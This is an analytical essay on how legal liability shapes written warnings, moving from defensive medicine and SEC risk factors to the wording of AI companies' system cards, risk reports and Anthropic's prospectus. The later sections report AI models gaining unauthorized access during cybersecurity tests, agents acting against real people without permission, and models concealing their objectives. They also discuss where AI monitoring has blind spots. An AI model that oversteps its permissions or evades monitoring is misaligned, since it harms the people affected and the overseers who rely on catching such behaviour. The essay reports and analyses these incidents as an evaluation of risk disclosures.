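Waxman and colleagues expected that making lawsuits harder would have a large effect in emergency departments if it did anywhere, because emergency doctors know little about their patients, can easily order scans, and often say they practice defensively. Between 2003 and 2005, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made it much harder to sue emergency doctors by requiring patients to prove gross negligence. This is usually read to mean that the doctor knew serious injury was likely and went ahead with conscious indifference. The researchers compared about 3.9 million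 emergency visits by Medicare patients in these states and their neighbors from 1997 to 2011.

Waxman and colleagues measured scans, hospital admissions and average charges in each state, nine outcomes in all. They could attribute a reduction to the reforms in only one, average charges in Georgia, which fell by 3.6%. A null result can mean only that the data were too noisy to show an effect, so the margins of error matter. In Texas, 23% of patients had a CT or MRI scan, and the 95% confidence interval allows for a fall of at most 1.2 percentage points, or roughly one scan in 20. In a survey they cite, Massachusetts emergency physicians called 30% of their CT scans defensive. If that figure were also right for Texas, and those scans depended on the law, many of them should have disappeared. The Georgia data are less informative about scans, because the interval allows for a fall of up to 3.3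 percentage points, about one scan in seven.

By contrast, *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* (Quinn, Chung and colleagues, 2020) found that doctors admitted more lower-risk fainting patients to the hospital in places with more malpractice claims. Across 519,724 emergency visits between 2008 and 2017, the share admitted was 7 percentage points higher for every additional claim per 100,000 people. But places with different claim rates may also differ in many other ways. Waxman and colleagues' result is better evidence of the law's own effect because they followed the same hospitals before and after a change in the law.

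Courtemanche and Garuccio, with a grant from the Kentucky Hospital Association, assessed more than 100 pieces of evidence for the newest review and found mixed results. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce the use of many services without making patients worse off. But they found no clear effect on diagnostic tests, the care that doctors most often describe as defensive. For childbirth, they counted ten findings that reforms reduced intensive procedures, ten that reforms increased them, and 30 of no detectable effect. Another review, *Defensive healthcare practice*, cites earlier work in which about half of the studies linked malpractice reforms to lower health spending and half found no significant effect.

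Legal threats thus seem to change a few percent of care in some settings and have too small an effect to measure in others. *Defensive Medicine* (Katz, 2019) estimates that defensive practice accounts for about 2.8% of US health spending. That is a lot of money, but much less than one might guess from a survey in which nine in ten doctors say they practice defensively.

### Why surveys suggest a larger effect

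Part of the gap between surveys and natural experiments arises because most surveys measure the share of doctors who give defensive care, while natural experiments measure how much care patients receive. Suppose 93% of doctors give defensive care to one patient in 20, and that it accounts for those patients' entire bills. Defensive care would then make up 0.93 × 5%, or about 4.7%, of all spending. A survey finding of 93% and a spending effect of 5% could therefore both be correct.

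This doesn't explain the Massachusetts survey, in which doctors estimated the share of scans they ordered for fear of a lawsuit. They may have overestimated how much the law influenced them. A doctor who orders a scan for several reasons may name the risk of a lawsuit because it is the most irritating reason, or the easiest to blame on someone else. If the law changes, the doctor still has the other reasons to order the scan. Waxman and colleagues conclude that physicians are "less motivated by legal risk than they believe themselves to be". They think a more general aversion to risk, habit and money keep the cautious option the easiest. The Pennsylvania doctors also had a financial interest in their answers, since evidence of widespread defensive medicine would support laws that might lower their premiums.

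Doctors also misjudge their risk of being sued. DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging* reports that in 2002 Joann Elmore, who studies breast-cancer screening, asked radiologists how likely they were to be sued over breast imaging in the next five years. Their median answer was 41%, but only 8% had faced such a claim in the previous five years. In 2006 the figures were 35% and 10%. Katz adds that doctors' perceptions of malpractice rarely match how strict their own state's law is. A reform can therefore make lawsuits rarer without making doctors feel safer, in which case they have no reason to change what they do.

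Natural experiments can also understate the effect of fear of lawsuits. A cap on damages does not reduce the time, stress and loss of reputation that a lawsuit brings, and these matter a great deal to doctors whose insurers pay the damages. Kessler and McClellan later estimated that cutting the burden of legal defense by a quarter would reduce treatment of elderly heart patients by about 6%. Doctors may also keep practicing the way they learned to under the old law, particularly if they keep copying colleagues who learned the same way.

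Surveys are therefore good evidence that doctors feel threatened by lawsuits, but they don't reliably measure how much the threat changes doctors' decisions. Natural experiments measure how doctors respond to a particular legal change, and that response may be smaller than the total effect of living with lawsuits for decades.

### Whether caution protects the doctor

Defensive medicine makes sense for doctors only if it makes them less likely to be sued. Jena and colleagues linked more than 18 million Florida hospital admissions between 2000 and 2009 to the malpractice records of 24,637 physicians. They ranked the doctors in each specialty by their patients' average hospital charges, adjusted for age, diagnosis and other patient characteristics, and then checked which doctors faced a claim over care they gave the following year.

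Higher spending was associated with significantly fewer claims in six of the seven specialties. Among internists, the lowest-spending fifth had charges of about $19,700 per admission and a 1.5% chance of a claim, compared with about $39,400 and 0.3% for the highest-spending fifth. Among obstetricians, the fifth who performed the fewest caesareans had a 5.7% chance of a claim, compared with 2.7% for the fifth who performed the most.

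The pattern also appeared when the researchers followed the same doctors over time, so it doesn't just reflect permanent differences between careful and careless doctors. But they had no direct measure of how ill the patients were, and couldn't tell whether the doctors who spent more were doing so defensively. Patients may sue less because extra care prevents injuries, or because doctors who order more also visit and explain more, since many claims follow a failure of communication. Either way, doctors who believe that doing more protects them from lawsuits could be right, and they have little reason to limit spending when the patient is insured.

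### Reports that somebody else has to act on

A radiologist's work is closer to writing a system card, because the radiologist writes a judgment that someone else uses to make a decision. When a screening mammogram looks suspicious, the radiologist can recall the patient for more tests. Missing a cancer can lead to a lawsuit, whereas recalling a healthy patient mostly burdens that patient, with lost time, expense and worry.

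Elmore and colleagues (2005) surveyed 124 radiologists who read mammograms and linked their answers to records of their work. About half had faced a malpractice claim, though only 15% had faced one over mammography. Three-quarters worried about the effect of lawsuits on their field, and 58.5% said this worry had moderately or greatly increased how often they recommended a biopsy. But the survey answers had no direct association with the radiologists' performance in practice, Elmore says in AuntMinnie's *Part II*.

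Elmore suggests that the radiologists were too alike for the comparison to work. Most recalled many patients, and their answers clustered at the worried end of a five-point scale. If nearly everyone is afraid, comparing degrees of fear reveals little about its effects. The result therefore doesn't rule out lawsuits as a cause of high recall rates, but it doesn't support the radiologists' own account either. The radiologists also believed that fear of malpractice influenced their colleagues' recommendations more than their own, which is another reason to distrust self-reports in this area.

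Radiologists can also protect themselves through wording alone. One might describe a small shadow on a lung as "almost certainly benign", while another might write "malignancy cannot be excluded". The second phrase is true of a great many shadows, and it shifts potential blame to the referring doctor, who will look negligent if they ignore a written mention of cancer and the patient later turns out to have it. The doctor may therefore order another scan even if they think the risk is tiny.

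The referring doctor can't easily tell from such a phrase what the radiologist really thinks, just as a reader of an intelligence estimate can't tell what "quite possible" means. Breast radiologists have partly dealt with the problem by giving each report a standard category that comes with a recommended next step.

Drug manufacturers have a similar reason to add warnings to their labels. A patient can sue a manufacturer for leaving out a side effect but is unlikely to sue because the list was too long. But a long list can hide the few side effects that should decide a doctor's choice between two drugs.

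A long list of side effects on a drug label doesn't prove that the manufacturer feared a lawsuit. Regulators require companies to disclose side effects, clinical trials record many symptoms that the drug may not have caused, and problems are more likely to be noticed when many people use a drug. A better test of whether fear of lawsuits makes labels longer would be to compare labels for the same drug in countries with different liability rules. Whatever the reason for its length, a label can be thorough and still hard to use, and so can a system card.

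### What carries over to AI documents

The medical evidence should make us careful with testimony about motive. An AI company employee's statement that lawyers insisted on a particular caveat is good evidence about that caveat, but the experience with doctors suggests that employees who attribute most of their caution to legal concerns may be exaggerating, even if they are sincere. For the same reason, a law that protects AI companies from lawsuits might not make their risk reports much franker. Writers may not trust the protection, or may keep copying the language used in the rest of the industry.

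The heart studies suggest that blame has the most influence where evidence is ambiguous and somebody else pays for the caution. Both conditions apply strongly to AI disclosures. Evidence about catastrophic risk is far more ambiguous than a heart patient's test results, and an author can add a caveat in a few words, while the reader has to pay for any precaution or investigation that follows. This is a reason to expect blame to affect the wording of disclosures more than it affects hospital spending. That is an inference, because the natural experiments measured scans, admissions and bills, and did not compare the wording of reports before and after a change in the law.

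Both forms of defensive medicine have rough equivalents at an AI company. Ordering an extra scan is like running an extra evaluation of a model, which may reveal something important whatever the motive. Refusing risky patients is like deciding not to run or publish a test whose result could be embarrassing.

The comparison with medicine is weakest on outcomes. Doctors see many similar cases and often learn what happened to the patients, so researchers could show that the extra heart treatment did very little by comparing deaths with and without it. AI developers have no such record for catastrophes. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Over ten years we should expect about 0.1 disasters without it and 0.05 with it, so most likely nothing happens in either case and the precaution looks useless even though it halved the risk. We therefore can't dismiss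 an AI company's caution as defensive just because no harm followed, though we sometimes can with a scan.

Doctors also know roughly what legal system they face. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that 31% of American physicians have faced a malpractice suit, and insurers, lawyers and hospitals have decades of experience with such cases. But courts have decided few cases about harm from advanced AI, so a company can't be sure which sentences in a system card would help or hurt it. That uncertainty could make its lawyers more cautious than the real danger warrants, much like Elmore's radiologists.

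Researchers also lack good comparisons for AI disclosures, because a handful of developers publish documents about models that people use nearly everywhere. No group corresponds to the soldiers who can't sue or the neighboring states that didn't change their laws. Researchers can compare a company's wording before and after a major lawsuit, but its models will have changed over the same period.

Finally, an emergency doctor often decides on a scan within minutes and largely out of habit, while a company can spend weeks on a risk report and have lawyers review every line. A company could therefore change its wording in response to a legal threat faster than doctors changed their habits. In this respect, an AI developer is more like a listed company warning its shareholders about risks than like a doctor.

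## What company filings show about warnings written for courts

Companies that sell shares in the United States have long written warnings knowing that a court might read them. Lawmakers and regulators have changed the rules for these warnings several times, so researchers can compare the wording before and after each change, which the medical studies didn't do. The warnings cover investors' losses rather than harm to the public, but the companies writing them also have to choose between informing readers and protecting themselves.

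### How the law rewards long lists of risks

A company that sells shares to the public must publish "risk factors", the main things that could make the shares a bad investment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, asks for "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In its rule, which the National Law Review reprints, the SEC discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company and tells them to put any they do list at the end.

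Until 2005, companies wrote risk factors mainly when they offered shares. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave other companies a reason to write them too. Congress worried that companies were keeping forecasts to themselves for fear of being sued, so the act created a safe harbor, a legal rule that shields speakers from liability if they meet certain conditions. According to *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014), the company must identify a statement as forward-looking and accompany it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make actual results differ from the forecast. It can put the warnings in its regular filings and refer to them in a press release.

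Suppose a chip maker forecasts 20% growth and warns that it buys a key part from a single factory. If the factory burns down and sales fall, shareholders who sue over the forecast will probably lose. They may lose even if something else caused the fall, because the law doesn't require the company to have warned of the actual cause. This protection, called the safe harbor, applies only to private lawsuits and doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public.

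In principle, the law gives more protection to specific warnings. The legislators who wrote it said that boilerplate, standard text used whatever the facts, would not be enough. Courts have since refused protection to warnings that were cursory, too cryptic for an average investor to understand, or not updated as the risks changed.

In 2005 the SEC required most listed companies to include risk factors in their annual reports. Paul Atkins, then a commissioner and now the SEC's chair, recalled in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* that the commissioners had expected two or three pages on what kept managers awake at night. The section is now one of the longest in an annual report, and Atkins called it "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten it by requiring a summary from any company whose risk factors ran past 15 pages. Many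 companies kept the long version and added a summary. Researchers at Deloitte and the University of Southern California examined 88 early filings under the new rule and concluded that risk factors were getting longer (*SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

Suppose, for example, that an extra paragraph costs $2,000 in lawyers' time and lowers the chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit by one in 10,000. The paragraph saves the company an expected $10,000, so it is worth adding even if no investor changes a decision because of it. The company doesn't count the time investors spend reading it.

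Judges may not reward specific warnings as much as the law suggests. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found that courts and SEC staff were less likely to fault risk factor sections that were long and had a lot of boilerplate. If that is right, lawyers have good reason to advise clients to pad these sections.

### Whether investors learn anything

Nelson and Pritchard found that companies more likely to be sued wrote more useful warnings, contrary to what we would expect if fear of lawsuits simply made warnings worse. They used annual reports from 1996 to 2010 to compare companies at high and low risk of a securities fraud suit. They counted the words in each company's risk factors, measured how closely the text matched the previous year's, and scored how hard it was to read.

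When disclosing risk factors was voluntary, companies at high risk of being sued wrote more, revised more and used plainer language than low-risk companies. Their disclosures were also more informative about how much their share prices would move over the following year. After the SEC made the disclosures compulsory, low-risk companies began to write more, revise more and use plainer language. The researchers could no longer detect a difference in how informative the two groups' disclosures were, although high-risk companies still wrote more.

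This is evidence that legal rules change what people write, and that the threat of blame can improve a warning. Companies at low risk of a lawsuit disclosed little until the SEC required them to disclose more. But companies at high risk differ from others in ways that statistical controls may miss. The three measures also cover only how long, fresh and readable a text is, not whether it identifies the right danger.

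Other researchers' findings seem to conflict. Campbell and colleagues (2014) studied risk factors from 2005 to 2008, the first years they were compulsory, and found that companies with longer sections later had more volatile share prices. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured how much of each section consisted of specifics such as names, places, dates and sums of money. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better able to judge those companies' risks. But Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that investors reacted less to risk factors after the 2008 financial crisis than before. The researchers suspected that fear of lawsuits had led companies to list risks whether or not they mattered.

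These findings can all be true at once. For example, three companies might have risk factors that fill 5, 10 and 15 pages and share prices that move by 20%, 30% and 40% in a typical year. If each company adds 20 pages of generic warnings over the next few years, the sections will fill 25, 30 and 35 pages. The riskiest company still has the longest section, so length predicts volatility as well as before, as Campbell and colleagues would expect. But investors learn nothing from the new pages, so their reactions weaken, as Beatty and colleagues found. A company that names the factory it depends on would still stand out, which is consistent with what Hope and colleagues found.

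The length of a risk section can also predict volatility without giving investors new information, since they already know that a young biotechnology company is riskier than a water utility. For the same reason, the number of caveats in a system card is a poor guide to how much a reader can learn from it.

Atkins has suggested two remedies, depending on what risk factors are for. If they are meant to inform investors, the SEC or the companies could publish common risks, such as natural disasters, in a separate document that annual reports would refer to. If they are mainly a defense against lawsuits, the SEC could create a new safe harbor for companies that leave out the effects of well-publicized events likely to affect most businesses. According to Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), the safe harbor was only an idea in February, and courts might struggle to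 decide which events it covers. The safe harbor would do little to make AI developers more frank about their own models, because the dangers of those models are specific to a few companies. Some people have proposed separate safe harbors for AI disclosures.

### When "may" describes something that has already happened

Two lawsuits show how a hedge can create legal risk for a company. In March 2018, Google found a software flaw that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. In the next two quarterly reports, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described a privacy failure as something that could happen. The press revealed the flaw that October, and shareholders sued.

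A trial judge dismissed the case, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived part of it. The judges held that a warning about a possible harm can mislead investors if the harm has already happened. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to settle for $350 million, so no jury decided whether it had misled anyone.

In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, although it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on many of them. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit let shareholders pursue a claim that this warning was misleading. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it later that month without deciding the question. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stood, and the suit could continue in the trial court.

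*The risk in disclosing risk factors* reports that some other courts agree with the Ninth Circuit's approach, some treat risk factors only as statements about the future, and some apply their own tests. A company that can be sued in several places has reason to write its risk factors to satisfy the strictest court.

The 1995 law's safe harbor covers only statements about the future, so it doesn't protect a misleading statement about the past. Cazier, Merkley and Treu (2020) studied which qualitative statements lead to lawsuits and found, as the law would lead us to expect, that optimism about the present or past carried more legal risk than optimism about the future.

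Lawyers have adapted their advice. In *Drafting Risk Factors in a New AI Era*, the law firm Cooley advises companies to describe the specific event if a risk has already occurred. It also advises them to leave out "but we're fine" disclaimers, which can weaken the legal protection, and to put any reassurance elsewhere in the filing. If a company follows this advice, readers learn something useful about what happened, but they can't learn from its risk factors how worried the company is.

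### AI risks in annual reports

Warnings about AI have spread quickly through company filings. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in 2025 that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies, most of them smaller. The share of reports that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, but many of the warnings were generic. *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that Deloitte and USC researchers found that 20% of S&P 500 companies disclosed three or more AI-related risks in one year.

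The increase has at least two plausible causes. Many companies began using AI during these years and so had new risks to report. Their lawyers could also see competitors adding AI paragraphs, and a company without one might look negligent after an accident. Specificity is a better guide than frequency to whether these warnings inform investors. A bank gives investors something to examine when it names the lending decisions it has handed to an AI system, but they already know that AI "may produce inaccurate results."

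### Anthropic's prospectus and its risk reports

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors before it sells shares, on October 26, 2026. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Meta went public in 2012, when such sections were generally shorter, and Quantinuum's section is long even though the company is not a frontier AI developer. The length is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are.

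The company had strong legal reasons to be thorough. The 1995 safe harbor doesn't cover an initial public offering, although an older court doctrine gives some protection to forecasts accompanied by specific warnings. Investors can also sue over an important omission from a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

The prospectus and Anthropic's safety reports both mention the danger of sabotage by a model working inside the company. In a risk document from April 2026, Anthropic describes a model that could "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" an organization's systems or decisions in ways that raise the risk of serious harm later.

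In the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. It warns that misbehavior by these models "could undermine that work" or introduce weaknesses into future models, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline".

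The two descriptions of the danger are similar, but Anthropic also rates the risk in its safety reports. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, it argues that the model "does not pose a significant risk" of this kind. According to a news report carried by Webull, in August the company raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", after seeing models misbehave while trying to finish difficult tasks. The passages about internal use that Nolan quotes from the prospectus don't include a rating. An investor who read only those passages would learn how the harm could happen but not how likely the company thinks it is.

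Immature science and secrecy don't explain why the filing leaves out a rating, because Anthropic had already published one. Fear of liability could explain the omission, since shareholders might quote the word "low" in court after a disaster. But the SEC asks companies to describe risks, not to estimate them, and companies in every industry are advised to keep reassurance out of their risk factors. Drafters following ordinary practice would have written much the same passage without thinking about this particular danger. That practice exists largely for legal protection, so the wording is still defensive in effect.

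The prospectus can sound more alarming than a risk report partly because lawyers remove comforting statements from risk factors. The difference in tone therefore doesn't by itself show that companies reassure the public and save the bad news for investors. Anthropic publishes both documents, so a careful investor can read them together.

Parts of the prospectus are specific. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to take administrator control, collect more credentials and open someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, which is more reassurance than Cooley's advice would suggest. The company also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future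 again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's rulings give companies a reason to include the words "have been", but that doesn't prove the rulings caused Anthropic to write them, especially as members of Congress were already asking about its models' intrusions.

The wording is weaker on the largest danger. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors learn that some people are worried, but not whether the company agrees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger to sound like a normal business, but Mills calls the filing unusually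 candid. Both have a point. Few companies tell investors that their product might endanger humanity, but the quoted sentence commits Anthropic to very little.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more definite elsewhere, putting the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. A careful lawyer would have good reasons not to present one person's guess as the company's assessment. Still, a reader deciding whether to support stricter regulation would learn more from that range than from a statement that people have raised concerns.

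Even a fully candid prospectus would be an incomplete warning for the public. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI companies need a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone other than investors. Some risks matter to both groups, such as Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. But investors can lose no more than they paid for their shares, while an accident could do far greater harm to other people. A risk could therefore be too small to affect the share price and still be well above the level at which a regulator would act.

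Anthropic's shares began trading in November, after it raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Shareholders can sue over misleading public statements even outside formal filings, so the company's system cards and risk reports carry a new legal risk. If later reports contain fewer ratings and more statements about what "could" happen, while the evidence about the models is just as good, fear of shareholder lawsuits will be a likely reason.

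## How system cards and risk reports word their risks

The usefulness of a cautious phrase in a system card or risk report depends mostly on what the company includes with it, such as a rule about what happens next or an account of how hard its staff looked for problems. Anthropic's documents are the easiest to test because the company argues for its ratings at length, but its practices may not be typical.

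### When doubt triggers safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under its ordinary safeguards. For every earlier model, the company had clearly ruled out serious help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4 and needed to study the question further, but it had not established that the model could give such help.

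On its own, "cannot rule out" fits almost any level of risk, but Anthropic's policy at the time tied it to a specific requirement. The company had to treat a model as if it had crossed the danger threshold unless it could show that the model fell short. Anthropic could still treat models differently under this rule. In its February 2026 risk report, it kept Sonnet 4 under the lighter protections because that model was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry.

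The stricter protections require money and effort. They include automatic filters that check conversations in real time, payments to people who find ways around the filters, manual vetting of customers who want an exemption, and controls against theft of the model. A company that only wanted to avoid blame could have published the phrase and released the model without adding these protections.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for "High" capability. It treated the system as High anyway and switched on the safeguards for that level.

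Both statements do well on three of the five questions. They name an event and the action that follows, and later tests could show that the precaution was unnecessary. Neither gives the likelihood of the event. That omission matters less than usual for the release decision, because the company had already chosen a response. It matters more to a government deciding how much to spend on defenses against biological attack, because the company's rule doesn't cover that decision.

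The public also saw only part of the evidence. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the new protections met the company's standard, but the published version leaves out trade secrets, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". Leaving out preliminary analyses is awkward when the company is acting on doubt, because rough figures can mislead people but may also be the best available guide to how large the doubt is.

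A rule of this kind helps readers only if the company carries out the promised action and keeps the threshold unchanged. Anthropic later found that it had partly failed to carry out the action. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for eleven months from May 2025, one of the safeguards against weapons-related misuse did not cover outside contractors' conversations with its models. The company apparently didn't know, and anyone who relied on its 2025 announcement had more confidence in the protections than the facts justified.

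Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. In 2026, the company changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be reasonable, since almost any capable research tool helps somebody. But if a company can change a threshold as its models approach it, being unable to rule out that a model meets it no longer commits the company to much.

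The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of the company's August report. He expects any leading lab to rewrite a threshold if one of its models crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and also to act responsibly if a model becomes dangerous without technically crossing one. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a release is pending, because people in a hurry easily find reasons to loosen them.

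### How "very low" became "low"

At least six times in less than a year, Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions in ways that could lead to catastrophe. The exact scope varied, but the wording was similar enough to compare.

| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Bowman and colleagues, pilot report | Very low, but not fully negligible |
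| February 2026 | Anthropic, report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, report on Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low, corrected from "low" |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, risk report | Low |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

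In April the company said the risk had risen but kept the same two-word rating. It also said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. That qualification was useful, but a reader who looked only at the rating would have missed it.

The June entry records a clerical error. The summary at the front of the card called the risk "low", but a later section called it "very low", so staff changed the summary to "very low" on June 25. Haste is enough to explain the mismatch. Seven weeks later the company adopted "low" as its actual rating, so a reader who had seen only the uncorrected summary would not have noticed a change.

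It is hard to tell whether the two words differ in any definite way. In February, Anthropic was quite exact about how bad the harm would be. It gave priority to sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half, from 10% to 15%, for example. But readers also need to know how likely the sabotage is. In that example, a 1% chance of sabotage would add 0.05 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and a 10% chance would add 0.5, and "very low" might plausibly describe either.

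Anthropic gave two examples of how it would describe probability. It would call serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything they did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior engineers with very little oversight. Readers most need help with cases between these extremes, and Anthropic's actual situation is somewhere in that range.

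Mowshowitz praises the August report's section of definitions, which covers what counts as misalignment and when it is pervasive, severe or unmitigated. But he doubts that anyone has a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", so he finds the conclusion "kind of vibey".

The structure of the August argument makes this more than a quibble about vocabulary. Anthropic divides the risk into parts and treats each part as a product of three factors:

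risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

Anthropic's report gives its estimates for many of these factors in words. Severe misalignment that is widespread but undiscovered is "very unlikely", and the company is "somewhat likely" to limit the catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists. Suppose one reader takes these to mean 0.5% and 70%. The chance of unmitigated harm is then 0.5% × 30%, or 0.15%. Another reader takes them to mean 5% and 55%, which gives 5% × 45%, or 2.25%. Both readings are reasonable, but the second gives a risk fifteen times as high.

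Mowshowitz also found an inconsistency in the report's ratings. One of its eight main claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a hidden flaw that somebody plants in a model, as "low". If the total risk is the sum of its parts, it can't be lower than that, yet Anthropic writes elsewhere that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The company may be using "low" more loosely in one place than in the other. If the report had used numbers, somebody would probably have caught the problem in a draft.

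### What moved the rating, and what followed

Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, including the intrusions by its own models covered in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, reported another incident on August 4. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, conducted across several models, an AI agent acted against real people or organizations without permission, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

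"Ten of 122 runs" is far more informative than "low", although the two describe different things. The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so 8% is not the rate at which models misbehave in ordinary use. Because the institute describes those conditions, readers can work out what the figure applies to.

The Next Web concludes that Anthropic raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence. That distinction seems too sharp to me, because the incidents were evidence. They suggested that models would overstep their permissions to finish a task, and that the company might not notice when they did. Both possibilities matter to an argument that relies heavily on catching bad behavior early.

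The new word is harder to link to a decision. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. The company did not plan to release an internal model called Model 2, but Mowshowitz can think of several possible reasons, including that the model may be specialized for internal work. Before using Model 2 widely inside the company, Anthropic held a formal review and tried the model in better-controlled settings. By the end of August, it had also changed its security and alignment work and was planning an independent review of the incidents.

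These are real precautions, and several might never have happened without the incidents. The company took them in response to particular failures or a more capable model. None of these accounts ties an action to the change in rating from "very low" to "low", the way the 2025 rule tied stronger safeguards to the words "cannot rule out". If the company had taken the same actions and kept the old rating, an outside reader would have had about the same information.

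### What "no evidence" is worth

Anthropic said it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Claude Opus 5.5. A statement like this can be true whether the tests were good or poor, but it is stronger evidence that no such flaw exists if the tests were good. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If the company's tests would catch such a flaw nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the reader's estimate to about 1%. If the tests would catch it only one time in five, the estimate falls to about 8%.

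The August report describes one such search fairly well, so readers can judge it for themselves. After discovering the gap in its contractor safeguards, Anthropic had another model search the affected conversations for harmful content. Staff then read the flagged conversations that didn't come from known testing, plus a random sample of those that did. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, the episode led Anthropic to see "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as quoted by The Next Web.

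Much of the report's case on misalignment also depends on what Anthropic has not observed. One argument is roughly that a model trying to cause catastrophic harm would need many attempts, and Anthropic monitors much of what its models do, so the company would probably catch at least one. Even if monitoring caught only 5% of attempts, the chance of catching at least one in 50 would be about 92%, because the chance of missing all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

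That holds only if the attempts are independent. If all 50 fall into the same blind spot, the monitoring can miss every one. Mowshowitz raises this worry about the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring, which cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but discarded most of the true alarms in two tests. He thinks losing true alarms at random would probably be tolerable, but losing them in a predictable pattern would be a serious problem. He also points out that Anthropic did not notice the intrusions in its cybersecurity tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

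He can make these objections because Anthropic published the weaknesses of its monitoring along with its conclusion. In the report's limitations section, Anthropic acknowledges that models may be better at evading oversight than it believes, and may recognize tests more often. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also concedes that many of its other claims would fail if models were better at evading oversight. This is an unusually clear account of what would show the conclusion wrong, though a model that evaded oversight well would also make the mistake hard to discover.

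### Uncertainty with and without numbers

In February, Anthropic called the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty". In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it wrote of one judgment, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty", and kept its biological safeguards unchanged. Both statements are probably sincere. "Substantial" presumably means more than "some", but a reader can't tell how much more.

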